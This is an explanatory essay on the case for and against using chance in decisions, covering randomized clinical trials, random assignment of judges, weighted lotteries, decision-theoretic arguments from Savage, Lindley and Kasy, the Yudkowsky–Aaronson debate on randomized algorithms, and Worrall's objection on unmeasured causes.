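# Why randomize a decision: the case for using chance in experiments and in legal selection

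## What it means to leave a decision to chance

Randomization means choosing among options with a device whose probabilities are fixed in advance and whose result nobody can predict or control. The device may be a coin, a shuffled pack of cards or a computer's random number generator. The alternative is a deterministic rule, which gives the same choice whenever the inputs are the same, such as treating the sickest patient first or sending every patent case to the judge who knows patents. People have drawn lots for thousands of years, to divide land, draft soldiers, break tied elections and, in the New Testament, choose a replacement for Judas. Medical researchers and many courts now use chance routinely, the researchers to decide which patients in a trial get the new treatment and the courts to decide who will judge a case.

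Both practices are odd, because both institutions employ people to base decisions on good reasons. A draw makes no use of what a doctor usually knows about which patients are likely to do well, or what a presiding judge knows about which colleagues are quick with tax law. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, a statistical study of Brazil's Supreme Court, ask why anyone should give up "(best-informed) deterministic decisions" for the roll of a die. The legal scholar Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, notes that a lottery with equal chances cannot distinguish among the people in the pool by skill, desire or anything else. Using lotteries for every decision would be disastrous. Samaha's example is a government that draws lots over whether to provide health insurance, how much of it, and to whom.

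So a draw, such as a coin toss, needs a justification. Since nobody chooses how the coin lands, the justification has to be for the decision to toss it. Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman, recognized this in his 1619 treatise on lots. Elster's *Taming Chance* (1987) restates his point by describing a draw as an intentional choice to decide by a mechanism that has no intentions.

### Random processes and random-looking results

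The word "random" can describe how a result came about or how it looks. The philosopher Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, calls these process randomness and product randomness. If a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, the process is random but the product is very orderly. Elster compares two strings of twenty digits, one that repeats 01 ten times and one with no visible pattern. A fair coin produces each string with the same probability, 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. The second string looks more random only because no description of it is much shorter than the string itself.

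Most people have poor intuitions about randomness. Elster cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked subjects to imagine twenty marbles, each going at random to one of five children. The subjects thought that an even split of four marbles each would turn up less often than 4-4-5-4-3. In fact, the even split is 1.25 times as likely.

Whether a decision can be justified depends on the process that produced it. In another of Elster's examples, ten of twenty pupils can have some benefit, and the teacher matches the class list against an irregular-looking string of ten ones and ten zeros. If the teacher picked that string by hand from the many equally irregular ones, the pupils may well suspect favouritism, and the irregularity gives them no reassurance. If a fair device happens to select every second name, they have nothing to complain of once they have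 satisfied themselves that the device is fair.

When nobody can inspect a selection process, its results are still evidence of whether it was fair. In the American draft lottery of 1940, the serial numbers ran from 1 to 9,000, and none of the first 2,400 drawn fell between 300 and 600. The probability of that in a fair draw is less than 1 in 10<sup>41</sup>. Poor physical mixing spoiled the 1970 draft lottery in a similar way.

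### Equal chances and unpredictable ones

Samaha separates three concepts of a random process. A *statistically* random process gives every outcome in a specified set the same probability. An *epistemically* random process gives outcomes that are equally probable as far as some observer can tell. For example, someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which face it favors, has no reason to bet on any particular face, even though the faces have unequal chances. An *orthogonally* random process follows a rule unrelated to any sound basis for the decision, such as the instruction to New York police to search the bag of every *n*th subway passenger. Under the definition used here, the subway rule is not randomization because it is deterministic, and a passenger who learns the number and counts the people ahead can avoid being searched.

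Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. Herodotus tells how Darius and other claimants to the Persian throne agreed that it should go to the man whose horse neighed first at an appointed place. Darius arranged for his horse to have been there beforehand with a mare, so he could predict the result when the other claimants could not. Anyone who uses a draw to keep interested people from steering a decision therefore has to ask what those people know. Calculating with the draw requires the actual probabilities, which the loaded die does not supply. Medical trials need both unpredictability and known probabilities. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for writing trial protocols, researchers should assign participants by a chance process "characterised by unpredictability", and can use a computer's random number generator or a table of random numbers.

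The probabilities in a random draw need not be equal. Eagle imagines someone rolling two dice and recording a 1 for a double six and a 0 for anything else. The record will be almost all zeros, yet the process is pure chance. Weighted lotteries also use unequal probabilities. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832 each citizen had one chance, while orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families had two. West German medical schools once scored their applicants and made the probability of admission proportional to the score. The United States recently adopted a weighted draw for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. Under a rule announced in December 2025, a draw weighted by wages replaces the old equal one from February 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DHS Announces Final Rule Establishing Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B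 Petitions* (2025). The blog post *DHS Issues Final Rule for Weighted Selection of the Highest Wages* (2026) explains that a worker in the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a worker in the lowest gets one. Because a draw can ignore more or less of the information about candidates, a defender of equal chances has to explain why it should ignore all of it.

### The doctor and the court

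Courts used chance to make decisions long before scientists did. Athens chose jurors by lot in the fifth century BC, and Elster reports that it began assigning magistrates to cases by lot a century later.

An early and clear example is an experiment on touch by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. They wanted to know whether there is a difference in pressure so small that people cannot feel it at all. One man, the subject, sat behind a screen with a fingertip on the end of a scale's beam, which pressed up against it. The other, the operator, either increased the pressure and then reduced it or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which. The colour of the next card in a shuffled pack settled the order each time, so that the subject could not guess what the operator was likely to do (Peirce and Jastrow, 1885, *On Small Differences in Sensation*).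 Shuffling sometimes produced long runs of one colour, which confused the subject, but they accepted this because a subject who knew that long runs could not happen could have used that knowledge to guess. The order was still somewhat predictable, because each pack of 25 held twelve cards of one colour and thirteen of the other, and they found that the subject had unconsciously got into the habit of keeping count and answering accordingly.

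The statistician Ronald Fisher made randomization a general principle at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. He later described his paper *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) as his first attempt to set out rational principles for such work. He wrote that experimenters had confused the aim of making their results more precise with the aim of getting a valid estimate of their error. His 1935 book, *The Design of Experiments*, also made randomization the basis of a significance test.

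Marcondes and colleagues treat the clinical trial and the court as versions of one problem. A litigant who could pick the judge would pick a sympathetic one. Patients who could pick their own treatment would likewise pick the one they preferred, and the wealthy and well informed would be best placed to get it. Those patients also tend to recover anyway, so the treatment they favoured would look better than it was. The two cases are alike in that people could steer the choice in their own favour, but not in much else, because a clinical trial exists to estimate a quantity, while a court has to reach a decision that binds the two parties before it.

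### Four patients

A small invented trial illustrates, with exact numbers, the role of chance in estimating a treatment's effect. Four patients, A to D, each receive a health score, where higher is better. Without treatment, they would score 0, 2, 4 and 10 respectively. Treatment adds 2 points to each score.

| Patient | Score if untreated | Score if treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
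| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 12 |

The two scores in a row are that patient's *potential outcomes*, the results the patient would have with and without the treatment. The effect of the treatment on the patient is the difference between them. Nobody ever sees both. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook that traces the notation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, describes the experimenter as seeing only half of such a table. For example, a doctor who treats B sees the score of 4 but never the 2 that B would have had without treatment.

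The doctor can treat two patients, leave two alone and compare the averages. An *allocation* is a complete list of who gets the treatment and who does not, and six are possible. The true effect is 2, so the error in the last column is the difference minus 2.

| Treated | Untreated | Mean, treated | Mean, untreated | Difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 3 | 7 | −4 | −6 |
| A, C | B, D | 4 | 6 | −2 | −4 |
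| A, D | B, C | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C | A, D | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| B, D | A, C | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C, D | A, B | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

None of the six gives the right answer, and two make a helpful treatment look harmful. The errors add up to zero over the whole table, but a real trial produces only one row.

Treatment adds 2 to the average of whichever group receives it, so the difference between the groups always equals 2 plus the gap between what they would have averaged without treatment. That gap is the error. When the doctor treats C and D, the gap is 7 minus 1, so the error is 6. *Balance* is similarity between the groups in the causes of the outcome other than the treatment, so in this example the error is the lack of balance. Perfect balance would need two patients whose untreated scores add up to 8, half the total of 16, but no pair does. The best available split puts A with D and B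 with C.

A *confounder* is a cause of the outcome that is distributed differently between the groups being compared. Suppose the doctor gives the treatment to the two fittest patients, C and D, perhaps because they seem able to tolerate it. The trial then shows a benefit of 8, four times the true effect, and the confounder is underlying health. Ding simulates 500 patients whom the treatment harms by about half a point on average. A "perfect doctor" who knows how each patient would respond treats only those it will not hurt, and the treated patients average 2.17 points more than the others. When a doctor who knows nothing about their responses flips a coin for each patient, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. The perfect doctor's choices are much better for the patients, but they make the comparison useless for estimating the average effect.

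In *random assignment*, chance divides people who are already in the study, either by a coin flip for each patient or by drawing one of the six allocations with probability 1/6 each. A draw can still select C and D, and the error is then 6, the same as when the doctor chose them on purpose. But the probability of drawing them is 1/6 regardless of the patients' health.

Even when chance decides who gets treated, comparing averages can mislead if some people are more likely to be treated than others. In *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness*, Sävje (2021) constructs a population in which treatment would give half the people one point and the other half nothing, an average effect of 0.5. Those who would gain have a 50 per cent chance of treatment, and the rest have a 75 per cent chance. Even in a very large study, the difference between the treated and untreated averages would be about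 0.4. An investigator who knows each person's chance of treatment can correct the estimate by giving more weight to people whose assignment was less likely, but knowing only that chance was used is not much help.

*Random sampling* is a separate operation that uses chance to choose which people from a larger population to include. If A to D are volunteers at one hospital, random assignment can support a conclusion about the treatment's effect on those four, but it doesn't show that they resemble patients elsewhere. Abadie and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, state random sampling and random assignment as two assumptions and show which results need only one of them. Courts use random sampling to call jurors from a list of residents and random assignment to give each new case to one of the judges already on the bench.

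The doctor cannot see the table of potential outcomes but usually knows something about it. A *prior* is a person's probabilities for the unknown facts before the data come in. Suppose the doctor has examined the four patients and thinks it 70 per cent likely that their untreated scores are 0, 2, 4 and 10, in that order, and 30 per cent likely that the order is exactly reversed. In both cases, treating A and D, or treating B and C, gives an error of 2 points in one direction or the other, while each of the other four allocations gives an error of 4 or 6. If a doctor with this prior draws at random from all six allocations, there is a two-in-three chance of getting a worse one than the doctor could have chosen.

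## The argument that a rational agent never needs to randomize

The doctor with a prior does better to choose an allocation than to draw one at random. This follows from a general fact about averages that applies to any agent with a prior and a way of scoring results.

The score is a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a result is. Statisticians who want to estimate a quantity usually use the squared error, so that an error of 6 counts nine times as much as an error of 2. The *expected loss* of an option is its average loss over the possible states of the world, weighted by the agent's prior. A *mixed strategy* leaves the choice among several definite options to a chance device. Suppose the options have expected losses L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>k</sub>, the smallest of these is L<sub>min</sub>, and the device picks option *i* with probability p<sub>i</sub>. Then:

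Expected loss of the mixed strategy = p<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>k</sub>L<sub>k</sub>

p<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>k</sub>L<sub>k</sub> ≥ p<sub>1</sub>L<sub>min</sub> + … + p<sub>k</sub>L<sub>min</sub> = L<sub>min</sub>

The first line holds if the device's result carries no information about the world and affects the loss only through the option it picks. The second holds because no option has a loss below L<sub>min</sub> and the probabilities add up to 1. So a draw can at most tie with the best option, and it is worse if there is any chance it picks an option with a higher loss.

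In the four-patient trial, the squared error is 36 if the doctor treats A and B or C and D, 16 for A and C or B and D, and 4 for A and D or B and C. The errors for these six pairs add up to 112, so choosing a pair at random with equal chances gives an expected squared error of 112/6, or about 18.7. A doctor who knows the untreated scores can get 4 by treating A and D, and so can the doctor who is only 70 per cent sure of their order.

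Suppose instead that the doctor knows the four scores are 0, 2, 4 and 10 but has no idea which patient has which. For this doctor, any two patients are equally likely to have any two of the scores, so every allocation has an expected squared error of 18.7, and so does a draw. In this doctor's view, the chance of an error of 6 is one in three whether she draws or treats A and B because their names come first in the alphabet, though drawing may feel safer. Randomizing is therefore as good as going by the alphabet here, but not strictly better.

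### Savage, Lindley and haphazard designs

The argument follows from the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Savage's agent has a personal probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. A coin toss between two acts cannot have a higher expected utility than both of them. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) cite Savage and observe that models of this kind cannot explain why experimenters so strongly prefer randomized trials. They take this as a sign that the models leave something out, rather than that experimenters are making a mistake, and propose a different model.

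The British statistician Dennis Lindley tried to keep both the theory and most of the practice. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, gives the averaging argument in terms of utility and concludes that randomization "can do no good, and may do harm". His second argument uses the conditionality principle, which holds that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments a researcher performs, the researcher should interpret the result as if nobody had ever considered the other experiment. On this view, the draw has no place in the analysis of the data either, so Lindley rejects significance tests, which depend on results that might have occurred but did not.

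Lindley nevertheless called Fisher's introduction of randomization a major scientific advance, and an invented trial with 80 patients shows why. Half of them get the treatment, and 50 per cent of the treated die, against 60 per cent of the untreated. The treatment appears to save lives, but it raises the death rate by ten percentage points in each of two kinds of patient, whose difference has gone unnoticed. The treated group happens to contain 30 of the hardier kind and 10 of the frailer, while the untreated group contains 10 and 30. Among the hardier patients, 40 per cent of the treated die and 30 per cent of the untreated. Among the frailer ones, the rates are 80 and 70 per cent.

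An experimenter therefore needs an allocation that has no connection with such hidden causes. A random draw tends to provide one, but there are so many possible causes that the draw may, by bad luck, be connected with one of them. According to Lindley, practitioners check the allocation they have drawn and draw again if, say, all the treated men have the same blood type. He asks why they need to draw it at all, since they could write one down and check it in the same way. He argues that an allocation only needs to be *haphazard*, meaning that the experimenter judges it to have no connection with any relevant cause. Random numbers are a convenient way to get such an allocation. In principle, a Bayesian (someone who reasons from a prior) could work out the expected utility of every allocation, but this would be laborious, the gain would probably be small, and the answer might change with slight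 changes in the prior. Lindley therefore thinks that randomizing is sensible advice in practice.

The weak point in this proposal is the inspection. Nobody in Lindley's example had noticed the two kinds of patient, so nobody could have checked for them. The experimenter's method of producing the allocation would therefore have to keep it unconnected with the hidden difference. A person who writes the list by hand may respond to a patient's frailty without realizing it, which a random number table cannot do.

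The philosopher Peter Urbach also took the Bayesian side in *Randomization and the design of experiments* (1985). He criticizes randomization as a remedy for extraneous causes and defends a Bayesian analysis of design instead.

### Kasy's best allocation

Lindley thought working out the best allocation was hardly worth the effort. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2016) has shown how to do it with a computer. *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* considers an experimenter who has already measured some of the participants' characteristics, such as age or an earlier test score, and wants to estimate the average effect of a treatment. The loss is the squared error of the estimate.

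Kasy's example has four people with baseline values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The treatment adds 1 to everyone's outcome, and each outcome includes random noise with a variance of 1. In the first version, a person's outcome rises linearly with the baseline value. In the second, it falls with the square of the baseline value. The table shows the expected squared error when the experimenter draws with equal chances from progressively shorter lists of allocations.

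| Allocations in the draw | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All with at least one person in each group | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Two people in each group | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| One treated from 0 and 1, one from 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 and 3 in one group, 1 and 2 in the other | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each step removes allocations with large errors, so the average error falls. Many experimenters already take the third step, called blocking or stratifying, in which they group similar participants and randomize within each group. Kasy argues that the same reasoning should lead them to continue until only the best allocations remain.

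To find the best allocation, though, the experimenter needs to know how the baseline affects the outcome, and some comparisons depend on it. Treating the people with values 0, 2 and 3 is slightly better than treating those with 0 and 2 in the first version (1.8 against 2.0) but worse in the second (12.4 against 10.0). This is the job of the prior. It gives a probability to each possible relationship between baseline and outcome, and Kasy generally uses one that favours smooth relationships, in which people with similar baselines have similar outcomes on average. The formula is simplest when there is one baseline characteristic and the prior allows only straight lines, with a slope that is as likely to be positive as negative. The expected squared error of the difference between the group averages is then

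s²(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>0</sub>) + v(x̄<sub>1</sub> − x̄<sub>0</sub>)²

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of treated and untreated people, s² is the variance of the noise, x̄<sub>1</sub> and x̄<sub>0</sub> are the average baselines of the two groups, and v is the prior variance of the slope. Groups of equal size minimize the first term, and equal average baselines make the second term zero. With several characteristics, the prior also determines how much an imbalance in age matters compared with an imbalance in income.

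Kasy recommends using the allocation with the lowest expected loss. If the characteristics vary continuously, there is usually only one, apart from swapping the two groups. With *n* participants there are 2<sup>n</sup> allocations, too many to check in a large trial, so he suggests that a computer draw 500 or more at random, only as a way to search, and keep the best. The chance that the best of 500 beats 99 per cent of all allocations is above 99 per cent. Kasy also has no objection to a final coin toss to decide which group gets the treatment, since swapping the groups usually doesn't change the expected loss. If the experimenter has measured no characteristics, ordinary randomization into two equal groups is as good as anything else.

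Kasy's main illustration, in the earlier working paper *Why Experimenters Should Not Randomize, and What They Should Do Instead*, is Project STAR, an experiment on class size that began in Tennessee in 1985. It randomly assigned pupils within each of 80 schools to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular ones of 22 to 25. Chance left some schools with unbalanced groups. In one school, the pupils in small classes were about four months older than the rest, and in another, far fewer of them received free lunches, a sign of poverty. Kasy took 8,590 pupils and searched for an allocation that balanced sex, race, date of birth, free lunches and school, without putting more pupils in small classes than the experiment had. The expected squared error under this allocation was about 19 per cent lower than under the real one.

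That figure depends on Kasy's prior, since nobody can run the experiment again with his allocation. In simulations he also found gains of up to 20 per cent, which shrank as the sample grew. An allocation that was best under one prior still did better than a random one when he judged it by another. A fairer comparison may be with blocking, which careful experimenters use. The gain over blocking was smaller, up to 14 per cent according to the abstract of a later version of Kasy's working paper.

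Kasy argues that an experiment can reveal a causal effect without randomization, which many researchers would dispute, as long as the experimenter controls who gets the treatment. He proves that if assignment depends only on recorded characteristics, then treatment is independent of potential outcomes among people who share those characteristics. However, the proof assumes that the participants are independent random draws from a population, so it still relies on chance in the sampling. That assumption fails for volunteers at one hospital, for example, because they are not a random sample of any population.

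### Yudkowsky and the computer scientists

Computer programs also make random choices, and in November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in two blog posts that they should not need to. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it. A program that enters random combinations will need 160,000 attempts on average, but one that goes through the combinations in order will need only about 80,000 on average, and never more than 160,000. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if adding randomness improves a program, the original must have been doing something worse than random, and a programmer who can see what it was can fix it without randomness. He allows exceptions when an adversary is trying to predict the program and when using everything the programmer knows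 would take too much computing.

The second post addresses an apparent counterexample, the weighted majority algorithm, which predicts yes-or-no events by combining the predictions of *n* "experts" (these may be programs). Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves an expert's weight after each mistake. The deterministic version always gives the answer whose experts have more total weight, while the randomized version gives each answer with a probability proportional to that total. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the deterministic version provably makes at most 2.41(*m* + log<sub>2</sub>*n*) mistakes, and the randomized version provably makes at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* on average. With 16 experts, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the limits are about 34 and 19.

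Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replies that the two numbers are guarantees for the worst possible sequence of events, which for the deterministic version is one that an enemy has designed to make it fail. The randomized version has a much better guarantee only because the proof does not let the enemy see the random numbers. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, and a reader who simulated both with independent experts found that it did. Yudkowsky also quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who believed that for every randomized method there is a nonrandomized one "that delivers better performance but requires more thought".

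The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments. He accepted the averaging argument, that randomness never helps once the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, but he disagreed that they are always fixed. In one of his examples, a quarter of the bits in a string are ones and the rest are zeros, and a program has to find out whether the ones are all in the left half or all in the right half. If the string has 1,000 bits, any deterministic program has to read at least 251 of them for some strings, because the ones can be in the places where it looks last. A program that reads bits at random has a one-in-four chance of finding a one each time, so it needs about four reads on average, whatever the string.

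Some readers complained that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. If the string is itself random, a deterministic program that alternates between the two halves does just as well. But Aaronson's average is over the program's own random choices and holds for every string, while the readers' average holds only if they are right about which strings are likely to come up. Yudkowsky suggested that computer scientists should stop saying "in the worst case" and say openly that they are imagining a superintelligent adversary. Aaronson accepted that description but defended the assumption, saying that theorists make it because they do not "presume to know which distribution over inputs" they will face.

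Bad inputs can also turn up without an adversary. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it is slowest on a list that is already in order, and such lists are common. A programmer who knows this could make it pick the middle item, as Yudkowsky's principle suggests, but another commenter pointed out that simple rules like this often do badly on real data. Picking at random avoids the problem and takes little computation. Yudkowsky can count this under his exception for limited computing resources, but that exception may cover most of the cases in which a working programmer would want to randomize.

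### The premises

The two-line proof is valid, so anyone who thinks that a rational agent sometimes has a reason to randomize has to reject one of its seven premises.

1. *There is one agent.* A single person chooses the allocation, holds the prior and bears the loss. In a clinical trial, sponsors, doctors, patients and regulators all have an interest in the result, and may want different ones.

2. *The agent has one settled prior.* Without it there are no expected losses to compare. Aaronson denies this premise when he asks for a guarantee that holds for every input, as do statisticians who want a method that works whatever the truth about the patients is.

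3. *Thinking and computing are free.* Lindley's defence of haphazard designs starts from the fact that they are not, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for it.

4. *There is no opponent.* The state of the world must not depend on how the agent chooses. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who can predict any deterministic rule, Yudkowsky agrees that it is best to play at random. Kasy extends his theorem to an agent who has no prior and judges each allocation by its worst case, but Kasy (2018), in *Causality and randomization*, a set of lecture slides, explains that this works only if the worst case can depend on the result of the draw. If it has to be fixed beforehand, a mixed strategy can be the best choice.

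5. *There is no audience.* The agent needs to convince nobody else, such as a regulator with a different prior who wonders why these particular patients got the drug.

6. *The agents trust themselves.* They know their own priors and act on them, and their hopes for the treatment do not influence whom they pick.

7. *Only outcomes matter.* The loss depends on which option the agent ends up with and not on how the agent got there. People who think that a fair chance is itself worth something to those who lose the draw reject this. Kasy treats fairness as a possible political constraint on experiments, and points out that his allocations spread a treatment more evenly across groups than a draw does.

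Fisher's significance test does not fit into the framework, because it uses the probabilities of allocations that the experimenter did not draw. Kasy concedes that such a test requires randomization. He says one could take this as an argument against the test, but he also offers the compromise of drawing at random from allocations that all have a low expected loss.

The third and sixth premises are about human limitations. A critic who rejects only those can accept that a perfect reasoner would never need to randomize and still advise doctors to do it. Rejecting the fourth or seventh premise is a stronger objection, because even a perfect reasoner can face an opponent or care about fairness.

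## How random assignment deals with causes nobody has measured

Lindley's haphazard allocation and Kasy's best allocation both depend on what the experimenter knows or suspects about the patients. But many causes of an outcome are unknown, and others are hard to record. In *There Is Cause to Randomize*, Larroulet Philippi (2022) imagines a researcher studying a job-training programme in India. People who take the training earn more than people who don't, but they may also be more motivated, and motivated people tend to earn more anyway. The researcher can record schooling, age and gender and compare people who match on all three, but will rarely have a measure of motivation or family connections.

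Motivation makes the effect of training hard to measure because it affects both who takes the training and how much they earn. If a coin toss decides who is trained, motivation no longer affects who takes it. Motivated and unmotivated people have the same chance of being trained, and so do people who differ in genes, diet or any other trait, including traits nobody has thought of. Motivated people still earn more, and one group may contain more of them, but only by chance.

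### Why the errors average out

In the four-patient trial, each patient is in the treated group in three of the six allocations. If the draw makes all six equally likely, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of being treated, however healthy they are. Averaged over the six allocations, the mean of the treated group is the mean of all four treated scores, (2 + 4 + 6 + 12)/4 = 6, and the mean of the untreated group is the mean of all four untreated scores, (0 + 2 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4. The difference is 2, the true effect, although no single allocation gives 2.

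The same argument works for any number of patients. Let Y<sub>i</sub>(1) and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) be patient *i*'s scores with and without treatment, and let T<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the patient is treated and 0 if not. If n<sub>1</sub> of the *n* patients are treated and n<sub>0</sub> are not, then:

Estimate = (1/n<sub>1</sub>) Σ T<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − (1/n<sub>0</sub>) Σ (1 − T<sub>i</sub>)Y<sub>i</sub>(0)

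The potential outcomes are fixed before the draw, so only the T<sub>i</sub> change from one draw to another. Every patient has the same probability of treatment, n<sub>1</sub>/n, so that is the average value of each T<sub>i</sub>, and the average value of 1 − T<sub>i</sub> is n<sub>0</sub>/n. Putting these in gives:

Average estimate = (1/n) Σ Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − (1/n) Σ Y<sub>i</sub>(0) = average effect of the treatment

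An estimate is *unbiased* if it equals the true value on average over all possible draws. The proof that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate assumes that every patient has the same chance of treatment, so it does not apply when a doctor always treats the two fittest patients.

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright criticize how people use randomized trials, but they call this theorem remarkable because it assumes so little. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they explain that it holds even if the treatment helps some people and harms others, and that nobody has to list the other causes of the outcome. However, the theorem holds only for averages. Suppose that in a very large trial a third of the patients in each group score 0, a third 1 and a third 2. The treatment may have done nothing to anyone, or it may have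 raised the 0s to 1 and the 1s to 2 and lowered the 2s to 0, so that most patients gained a point. The average effect is zero in both cases, but the median effect is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the trial cannot distinguish them.

The theorem also assumes that nothing except the treatment makes the groups differ after the draw. Deaton and Cartwright cite a large American trial of hormone replacement therapy in which side effects revealed the treatment to nearly half of the women taking hormones, but to only a small percentage of those taking the placebo. If women who know they are taking hormones behave differently or receive different care, the estimate can be biased even though the draw was perfect.

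### How far one draw can miss

An unbiased estimate can be wrong every time. Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, quotes a thought experiment by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland about two patients with heart attacks. A coin toss decides which of them gets the drug lidocaine. With or without the drug, one is certain to die within 72 hours and the other is certain to survive. Lidocaine will therefore appear either to always kill or to always save. The average of these two results is zero, which is the drug's true effect, but each result is as wrong as it could be.

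Randomization balances unmeasured causes on average over many imaginary draws, but not necessarily in the one draw that took place. Some descriptions of randomized trials leave this out. Deaton and Cartwright quote a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank which wrongly states that the estimated impact is the true impact, because the researchers have "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might explain the result. The quoted passage doesn't mention sample size either, so it would apply even to Greenland's two-patient example.

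The likely size of the error depends on how much the patients differ and how many there are. If the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's score, the *standard error*, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is:

Standard error = σ√(1/n<sub>1</sub> + 1/n<sub>0</sub>)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the untreated scores, which measures how spread out they are. For the four patients σ is about 4.3, and with two in each group the standard error is also about 4.3. Its square is 18.7, the expected squared error of a random draw calculated earlier. In a trial of 400 patients with the same spread of scores, 200 in each group, the standard error is 4.3 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.43. About 95 per cent of draws will give an estimate within two standard errors of the true effect, so between about 1.1 and 2.9 if the true effect is 2. Halving this standard error would take 1,600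 patients.

Researchers can often estimate σ before the trial starts. In Maziarz's example, a trial of a drug for high blood sugar, they can measure glucose in a sample of diabetic patients. The variation they find combines the effects of everything that influences glucose, so they can calculate the risk that chance will produce unbalanced groups even if they can't name any of the causes.

### Worrall's objection

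Urbach argued in 1985 that there is no reason to expect a physical randomizing device to balance unobserved causes better than any other method. He thought an experimenter could use any method, provided there was no evidence that it would produce unbalanced groups. Larroulet Philippi quotes some of his suggestions, which include assigning patients by the order in which they arrive or by the side on which they part their hair. Patients could also choose their own groups, as long as nobody told them which group would get which treatment.

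John Worrall, a philosopher of science and former colleague of Urbach's, turned this into a much-discussed attack on the status of randomized trials in medicine. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, Worrall (2002) disputes the common claim that randomization controls for all other causes, known and unknown. Taken literally, the claim is false, because chance can leave the groups unbalanced. A more careful version is that any given cause is unlikely to be badly unbalanced. Worrall replies that there are indefinitely many possible causes, so the probability that at least one of them is unbalanced "might for all we know be high".

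Suppose there are 100 independent causes, each with a 5 per cent chance of being badly unbalanced. The chance that at least one is badly unbalanced is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. The real number of causes may be far higher, since the human genome alone has three billion base pairs, as Deaton and Cartwright point out, and any of them might affect how a patient does. In *Why there's no cause to randomize* (2007), Worrall concluded that once an experimenter has matched the groups on the known causes, tossing a coin is harmless but has no further benefit.

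Worrall's reasoning about probability is correct. It damages the case for randomized trials only if a sound conclusion requires every cause to be balanced.

### Adding up the causes

The philosopher David Papineau had already answered Urbach in *The virtues of randomization* (1994) by separating two steps. The first goes from the results of a trial to the underlying probabilities, such as the probability of recovering with the drug, and the second goes from those probabilities to a conclusion about causes. Papineau conceded that the first step doesn't need random sampling but argued that random assignment is often essential to the second. If people who get the drug are more likely to recover, and a draw decided who got it, no hidden trait can explain both why they got the drug and why they are more likely to recover. The same reasoning rules out motivation as a hidden common cause in the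 job-training example. Worrall's objection still applies to the first step, because Papineau's argument doesn't show that the results of one trial are close to the underlying probabilities.

Deaton and Cartwright split the difference between the groups into two parts:

Difference in means = average effect among the treated + (S̄<sub>1</sub> − S̄<sub>0</sub>)

For each person, S is the sum of what all the other causes contribute to the outcome, and S̄<sub>1</sub> and S̄<sub>0</sub> are its averages in the treated and untreated groups. In the four-patient trial, S is the untreated score, and the term in brackets is the error. Only this total has to balance between the groups. If being older lowers the treated group's average score by a point, but having fewer smokers raises it by a point, the comparison is still accurate. Larroulet Philippi makes the same point against Worrall and Urbach, and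 adds that a big imbalance in the total is unlikely in a large randomized trial.

The formula for the standard error shows why the number of causes does not matter. Suppose 100 independent, equally important causes together produce the spread of 4.3 in the untreated scores. In the trial of 400 patients, at least one cause is almost certain to be badly unbalanced, yet the standard error is 0.43. Now suppose a single cause, perhaps one base pair in the genome, produces the whole spread. It has only a 5 per cent chance of being badly unbalanced, but the standard error is still 0.43.

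Each additional independent cause makes the outcomes vary more, because the standard deviation of the sum of two independent causes is larger than that of either one alone. In the preprint of his paper, Maziarz says that a large number of causes will cancel out, because the standard deviation of the sum is smaller than the two standard deviations added together, but the variation still grows with each cause. Researchers can account for the extra variation because it is part of σ, which they can estimate.

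### Estimating the error from the trial itself

The statistician Stephen Senn argues that Worrall overlooks how researchers analyse drug trials. All the patients in one group had the same treatment, so any differences in their outcomes must have other causes. Researchers use this variation to calculate how far apart chance could have put the groups' averages. They report the result as a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in, say, 95 per cent of draws.

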